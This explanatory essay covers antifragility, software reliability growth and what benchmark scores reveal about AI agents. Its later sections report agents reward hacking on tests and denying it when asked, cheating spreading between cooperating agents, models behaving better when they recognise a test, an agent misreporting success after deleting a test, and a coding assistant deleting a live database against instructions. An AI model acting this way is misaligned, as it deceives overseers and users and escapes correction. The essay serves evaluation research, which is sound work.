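According to *Working with Convex Responses*, which Taleb co-wrote, antifragility in the full sense requires a limit on losses as well as a convex response, and it applies only to one variable over a limited range. The oil option limits the buyer's loss to $1, but it gains only from swings in the price of oil, and it would be worthless if the seller went bankrupt.

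### Being right often and doing well

A strategy that loses money on average can still have a perfect record for a long time. Suppose it gains 1 in 99 periods out of 100 and loses 200 in the other. Its average result per period is

(99 × 1 − 200) / 100 = −1.01

A strategy with a 1% chance of a loss in each period has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of getting through 50 periods without one, so most people who watch it for that long will see a perfect record. If 20 fund managers follow the strategy independently, on average about seven of them will still have perfect records after 100 periods.

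The strategy breaks even if the loss comes once in 201 periods. By the calculation for failure-free runs, an investor who knows the size of the loss needs about 600 periods without a loss to be 95% confident that it is rarer than that. If the loss would be 2,000 instead of 200, the investor needs about 6,000. But an investor who has only a record without losses can't tell how large the loss would be, and so can't tell how many periods are enough.

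In each period, the reverse strategy has a 99% chance of losing 1 unit and a 1% chance of gaining 200. It gains 1.01 units per period on average, but has about a 60% chance of losing in all of the first 50 periods.

Taleb makes the much wider claim that rare events with enormous effects, which he calls black swans, shape much of history and finance, and that past data can't show how likely they are. According to a review of *Antifragile* published by the LSE (2013), he thinks people who say afterwards that they nearly predicted such an event are confusing explanation with prediction. He advises people to examine how much they would gain or lose from these events instead of trying to predict them.

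His best-known illustration is a turkey, adapted from a chicken in Bertrand Russell's work. A farmer feeds the turkey every day for 1,000 days, and each meal gives it more reason to expect another. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for software that has never failed would put its chance of surviving the next day at 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. The farmer kills it for Thanksgiving that day, when its record is longest and its confidence is highest.

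The slaughter doesn't surprise the farmer, and anyone who knows why farmers feed turkeys could predict it without any record of this particular turkey. The example therefore supports Taleb's warning about relying on past data alone, but not the stronger claim that nobody can predict such events, since people who know what produced the data sometimes can.

*Book Review* describes another of Taleb's examples, which contrasts two brothers. John works for a bank and gets $3,000 every month. George drives a cab and averages the same amount, but his income varies. John's income looks safer until the bank fails and he gets nothing, whereas George can tell from his bad months that he needs to find other work. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, objects that bankers earn high salaries partly to compensate for this risk. A fragile position may therefore be worth taking if it pays enough.

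The same objection applies to options. If oil is equally likely to cost $8 or $12 next year, an option to buy at $10 will pay nothing or $2, so it is worth $1 on average. A buyer who pays $1.20 will lose 20 cents on average, although the payoff is still convex. If everyone instead thinks $5 and $15 are equally likely, the option is worth $2.50, and a seller will charge about that much. The buyer profits on average only if oil prices vary more than the seller allowed for in the option's price.

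Falkenblog's *Taleb Mishandles Fragility* (2012), a hostile review by the economist Eric Falkenstein, argues that people usually pay too much for this kind of protection. Falkenstein reports that the VIX, which measures the volatility implied by American share option prices, had historically been about one percentage point higher than the volatility that followed. He adds that good habits can have fragile payoffs. For example, being nice to strangers is a good rule even though it occasionally goes very badly. Taleb's advice to seek convexity thus depends on people underestimating rare events by enough to make convex bets worth taking. They may do so in some areas of life, but each case needs its own evidence.

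### Gaining from one's own failures

An oil option gains from large price swings, but the swings don't change the contract. People often use "antifragile" differently, to describe a system that improves because something went wrong. *Beyond Resilience* (2026), on protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks, distinguishes the two. A system can respond convexly to stress and still fail to improve after a disruption, so showing improvement requires comparing the system before and after.

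*RESMETRIC* (2025) offers a way to measure antifragility by tracking how well a system copes with successive disruptions. A system that does better each time scores at least 1, and one that does worse each time scores 0. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) tests whether the way groups of cooperating language models respond to stress is compatible with later improvement, but it doesn't test whether they have improved.

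Debugging is a clear example of learning from failure, because programmers find and correct the fault each time a program fails. Littlewood and Strigini followed a command and control system through 130 failures and used a statistical model to estimate, at intervals, how long the system would run on average before failing again.

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
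|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

*Both columns of times use the same unit.*

The program gained from its failures, since by the end it ran more than three and a half times as long between them. But each improvement took more testing than the last. After 40 failures, the total testing time was about 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the extra testing time was about 89 times the increase in that estimate.

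Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Once programmers have fixed those, they wait longer for each new failure and gain less from correcting it. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults and no others would fail about once every five years, and fixing the fault responsible would reduce the failure rate by only 0.1%.

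A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one. Programmers can be confident that it hasn't only after the corrected program has run for a long time without failing. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to increase it.

Testing software under extreme stress can help programmers find faults, but it is poor evidence of how reliable a program will be in ordinary use. A bridge that holds 50 tonnes will very probably hold 20, because the strain on it increases steadily with the load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually lacks this continuity. It fails because of particular combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress is too high.

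The same lack of continuity can make Taleb and Douady's check fail. The multiplication routine that keeps only sixteen binary digits gives the right answers for 150 × 150, 200 × 200 and 250 × 250, so its accuracy looks stable around 200. But at 256 × 256 it returns 0, and nothing in the earlier results shows that the limit is near.

### Objections to antifragility

Some critics think Taleb has only given an old idea a new name. Falkenstein notes that options traders already called convexity "gamma" and knew its benefits and its price. Advisor Perspectives' *Nassim Nicholas Taleb to Prevail in an Uncertain World Get Convex* (2013), a more sympathetic account, also describes the idea as convexity renamed, because Taleb didn't think the word "convexity" would appeal to most readers.

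Taleb and Douady reply that their theory goes further than Jensen's inequality, which deals only with averages. They choose a breaking point K and calculate how quickly the expected harm beyond K rises as conditions become more variable. Suppose a river swings four feet above and below its usual level, and a town floods when the water is five feet above it. If the swings grow to six feet, the average level stays the same, but the town now floods at every peak. This is a useful addition, but Falkenstein objects that the choice of K is subjective and that nobody can test estimates of events whose probability is unknown. The town can set K from the height of its banks, but it can't work out how much to spend on raising them without some idea of how often the river will reach that height.

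Another complaint is that people decide what is antifragile in hindsight. Alexander says that Taleb calls Spartan foot soldiers antifragile and bloggers fragile without giving an argument. The soldiers needed flat ground and unbroken ranks, while Alexander's blog gained readers in every recent crisis. He also wonders whether options, evolution and exercise have enough in common to deserve one word. On Falkenblog (2019), Falkenstein argues that becoming stronger through small stresses, as muscles do, isn't antifragility by Taleb's definition.

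Taleb answers in *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature*, that we can judge an item without knowing its history if we know whether harm or benefit accelerates as the stress increases. This is a good answer for an option, whose contract fixes the payoff at every price, and for a road with a known response to traffic. It doesn't help with soldiers or bloggers unless we know which stress is at issue and how they respond to it. *Antifragile Behavior Change Through Digital Health Behavior Change Interventions* gives the similar example of a student who improves after criticism, and so is antifragile to it, but may still be fragile to long classes. As for exercise, a defender could say that alternating hard effort with rest does more good than steady moderate effort. That would be a convex response, but only measurements could establish it.

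A system can also gain from failures that destroy its parts. When a restaurant closes, other cooks may learn from its mistakes and diners may eat better, but the owner has still lost the business. Taleb accepts this, and his theory holds that start-ups or city-states can be individually fragile while the system they belong to is antifragile. His position is consistent, but a system's ability to learn from failure isn't reassuring to someone who depends on one of its parts. A hospital may end up with an excellent diagnostic program because it tried nine bad ones first, but the patients those nine misdiagnosed were still harmed.

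The system gains from failures only if enough of it survives. If 100 restaurants fail one at a time, the remaining cooks can learn from each closure, but if a contaminated delivery from a shared supplier closes them all, no cooks remain to learn from it.

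## What test scores show about AI systems

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as a web browser. Suppose two agents each succeed in 90% of their runs on a set of 100 tasks. The first always fails the same ten tasks, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any task on any run. A tester who runs each task once will score both agents at about 90% and won't see this difference.

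Two agents can both score 90% on a test of 100 tasks when one always fails the same ten and the other has a 10% chance of failing each task. A second run will usually reveal the difference, because the first agent will fail the same ten tasks again, while the second will fail only about one task both times. Over eight runs, the first agent solves 90% of the tasks every time, and the second solves only about 43% every time (0.9⁸).

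Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a formula for outcome consistency. If there are T tasks and the agent succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on each one, then

consistency = (1/T) × [ (2p̂₁ − 1)² + … + (2p̂_T − 1)² ]

The first agent's share is always 0 or 1, so every term is 1 and its consistency is 1. The second agent's share is close to 0.9 on every task if there are enough runs, so its consistency is about (0.8)², or 0.64. With only five runs per task it would average about 0.71, because it would succeed on all five runs of most tasks by luck. An agent that fails every task on every run also has a consistency of 1, so consistency means little without the success rate.

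The more consistent agent isn't always the better one. If someone can check each output, the second agent can try again until it succeeds. Even without a checker, taking the majority answer from five independent runs would raise its accuracy to about 99%. Rerunning the first agent doesn't help, but once its users know which ten tasks it fails, they can give those tasks to a person. If an airline lets the second agent decide each refund request in a single run, it gets neither benefit, and two customers with identical claims may get different decisions.

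### Fifteen models and four kinds of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 valid airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires agents to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task's instructions in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

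| Dimension | What the researchers measured | How newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs had the same result, took similar steps and used similar resources | Little improvement |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survived faults, new formats and reworded instructions | Most models already coped well with faults and formats; the effect of rewording varied widely |
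| Predictability | Whether confidence matched the success rate, and whether it was higher on the tasks the agent solved | Better at the first; better at the second only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often agents broke rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm this could do | Fewer violations, and serious ones were rare |

The researchers averaged the first three dimensions into an overall score. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, although accuracy rose steadily on both. They excluded safety from the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still have a high score.

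An agent can do well on one part of predictability and badly on the other. One that reports 90% confidence on every task and solves 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which outputs to check. On GAIA, newer models had become better at estimating their overall success rate without becoming better at identifying the tasks they would fail.

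Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Surprisingly, agents handled broken tools better than reworded instructions. Rewording did more damage on GAIA than on τ-bench. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of a question can start a completely different web search, while an agent on τ-bench has few actions to choose from.

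The study used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A different scaffold might have given different results. The safety results depend on another language model's judgement, and the choice of measures is partly subjective. Where possible, the researchers used the setting that makes a model's outputs least random, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since. The study is therefore better evidence that accuracy can improve without reliability improving than of how reliable the best agents are now.

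### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and his colleagues argue that reliability still needs to be measured separately from capability, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Some people object that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and his colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent.

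The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because even imperfect accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. The function (2p − 1)² is convex, so by Jensen's inequality an agent with accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 70% accuracy that minimum is only 0.16. At 90% it is 0.64, so the second agent is as inconsistent as a 90% accurate agent can be. At 99% it is 0.96, so an agent with a nearly perfect score on a test must also be highly consistent on it.

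But this minimum applies only to the tasks and conditions of the test. An agent can be 99% accurate on the original instructions and much worse on reworded ones. Even if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, assuming its mistakes are independent. Those mistakes could be anything from a misnamed folder to a deleted database. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

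### Learning from a test that agents have nearly solved

When the best agents solve nearly every task in a benchmark, developers usually replace it with a harder one. Nadgir and colleagues argue that the original can still be useful. They ran five agents another five times each on the repaired version of CORE-Bench, in which agents rerun the code behind scientific papers. The more accurate agents were also more consistent, as we would expect from the minimum, but five agents is a very small sample.

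The agents' confidence was a poor guide to whether they succeeded. They succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of only 32.1%, and none did better than chance at giving higher confidence to successful runs. Their confidence fell when commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the run succeeded. The Princeton study, by contrast, had found every agent severely overconfident on τ-bench. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so adjusting its confidence downwards to correct for the τ-bench result would make it less accurate on the other test.

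Results on the repaired test also depended on the scaffold. At the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with the Codex CLI scaffold and 51.3% with CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 tasks. This is an example of the generality problem, because "Claude Opus 4.5" names a type of method that includes both combinations of model and scaffold, and a score for one doesn't tell a user which tasks the other will fail. Agents with equal scores can also differ in cost. GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.4's 97.4% at a high reasoning setting and cost about 60% less.

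Nadgir and colleagues then measured whether an agent helps people do this kind of work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, using an agent in half of them. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit, while none of the sessions with it did. But the participants were researchers on the study and knew when they were using the agent. They also had no verified answers to check their results against, so the experiment measured speed but not correctness.

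### Repeating the same wrong answer

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one correct answer. A second version of each problem added a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the answer. The models answered each version five times. When the instructions asked for an explanation, the share of correct answers fell from 0.622 on the original problems to 0.491 on the altered ones. The irrelevant passage therefore reduced correct answers by about a fifth, whereas most agents in the Princeton study had coped well with new date formats.

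The models' answers were almost as consistent on the altered problems as on the original ones. Akimitsu scores consistency as (5 − a)/5, where a is the number of times a model changes its answer over five runs. The average was 0.878 for the original problems and 0.869 for the altered ones. A score of 0.869 means the answer changed from one run to the next only about 16% of the time, yet about 51% of the answers were wrong. Even if every change followed a wrong answer, the models repeated roughly two-thirds of their wrong answers on the next run. Someone who ran a model twice and trusted it whenever the answers agreed would often be misled.

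Akimitsu also reports that the extra passage made models with no reasoning mode repeat wrong answers more consistently, while models that reason by default became slightly less consistent. The evidence for the first claim is weak. It comes from only five models, whose consistency rose by about 0.017, or one fewer change of answer in every twelve sets of five runs. The measure also counts repeated right answers. Both groups lost a similar amount of accuracy.

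The written explanations contained little sign of the errors. A model's answer followed from its written reasoning in 86% of cases without the extra passage and 85% with it. Checking only the answers to problems that look difficult wouldn't help much either. The passage reduced accuracy by 17.6 percentage points on the problems the models had rated easiest and by 6.1 on those they had rated hardest. Part of that gap exists because models had never solved many of the hardest problems and so couldn't do worse on them.

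### Passing a test by cheating

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task, by exploiting a weakness in how the test checks its work. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the same behaviour can earn an agent undeserved reward during training. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives more of the tracker's results, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

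An agent that cheats independently in 0.8% of runs has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs. That rate also may not hold for other tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from four companies and found that some almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more on harder versions, perhaps because their training discourages cheating only when they can solve the task honestly. If so, a low rate on manageable tasks is weak evidence about the difficult ones that people most want help with.

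Agents that work together may cheat far more than the same agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that agents rarely cheated alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Failures that spread this way aren't independent, so multiplying the rates for single agents doesn't give the risk for a team.

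Cheating can account for a large part of a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined the transcripts of 22 models attempting 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some models' scores were up to five times too high, so a ranking by pass rate could put a weaker model that cheats above a better one. Instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating, from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest version, but four models cheated more when told not to.

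Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Training towards a test

As with Chatbot Arena, training a model on cases like those in a test can raise its score even if it never sees the test questions. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) describes attempts to reduce misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training on cases like those in one test improved the models' scores on that test but not their results in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which was much less like the test, reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

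In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 20% of cases, both in a test and elsewhere. Training on cases similar to those in the test then reduces the rate to 1% in the test but only to 19% elsewhere. Before the training, the test accurately measured how often the model misbehaves in general. Afterwards it understates the rate elsewhere by a factor of nineteen, even though nobody has changed or leaked a question.

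The low rate of misbehaviour would be just as likely if the model had only learned to handle that kind of case, so the test is no longer a severe test of the wider claim. A separate audit can be severe if developers don't also train towards it. A good test result after the advice training is better evidence of a general improvement, because familiarity with the test is less likely to explain it.

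### Recognising a test

The evidence is weaker still if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved far more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* makes the same comparison for cheating on a programming task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a March 2026 Anthropic study of test recognition, which concerned Claude Opus 4.6's performance on the BrowseComp benchmark.

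These comparisons can't establish that recognising the test caused the difference. A model may be more likely to call an implausible scenario a test, and the implausibility itself might affect the model's behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has, in which case the researchers will put that run in the wrong group.

Even imperfect recognition could distort a score badly. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases that it takes for tests and 10% of cases that it takes for real. It correctly recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Its rate of misbehaviour will then be

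0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

in testing, and

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% ≈ 9.6%

in use. Running more tests would only measure the 2.8% more exactly. The i.i.d. assumption fails here because of a difference that testers can't remove by sampling more widely, since every case in a test is a test. They can only make it harder for the model to notice.

### What evaluators add to a score

Repeated runs show whether an agent's failures are consistent or random, but they don't replace a larger set of tasks. Five runs on 26 tasks give 130 results. For the agent that fails at random, these results are independent, so its measured success rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The agent that always fails the same tasks has a margin of about 12 points, the same as after one run, because the four extra runs only repeat the first run's results.

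New tasks guard against leaked questions and against developers tuning an agent to a particular test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that can generate new versions of a task, for example by renaming the fields in a database or changing how often a tool fails. They also recommend retesting agents periodically, because the websites and databases that agents use keep changing. But generated tasks vary only in ways that somebody thought to include, so an agent may still fail on other kinds of change.

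Reading transcripts can reveal how an agent passed a test. When evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, examined transcripts from a cybersecurity benchmark, they found cases where a model had passed by looking up the solution online. Transcripts are often too long and numerous for people to read in full, so evaluators use language models to search them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, and that running extra hidden tests on the agents' programs improved detection only slightly. A person still has to decide whether ambiguous cases count as cheating.

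Studying real use avoids the artificiality of a test. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions between people and coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions. In one case, an agent reported that it had finished converting a set of tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. With so many sessions, the margin of sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. But real tasks don't come with an answer key, so this kind of study can miss errors that leave no sign in the transcript. It also comes too late to prevent the first failures.

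How much evidence of reliability an agent needs depends on how its output is used. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful programming assistant, because a programmer reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the same agent could be unacceptable if it worked unattended.

For more dangerous uses, developers can write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose, with evidence for each step. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. A safety case can rely on protections outside the system as well as on the system's test scores. Suppose an airline's agent must never refund more than $500 without a supervisor's approval. In tests, it tries to do so in one of every 1,000 requests, and separate payment software fails to block one in 10,000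 of those attempts. If the two failures are independent, an unauthorised refund will go through about once in 10 million requests.

The airline could support the figure for the payment software by showing that it blocked about 30,000 attempts without a failure, which is far easier than observing 30 million requests. Reviewers can then challenge each step separately. They might ask whether the agent attempts more large refunds when it doesn't recognise a test, whether it could alter the payment software, or whether the requests that lead the agent to make mistakes also make the software fail. If they do, the true risk could be many times higher than one in 10 million.
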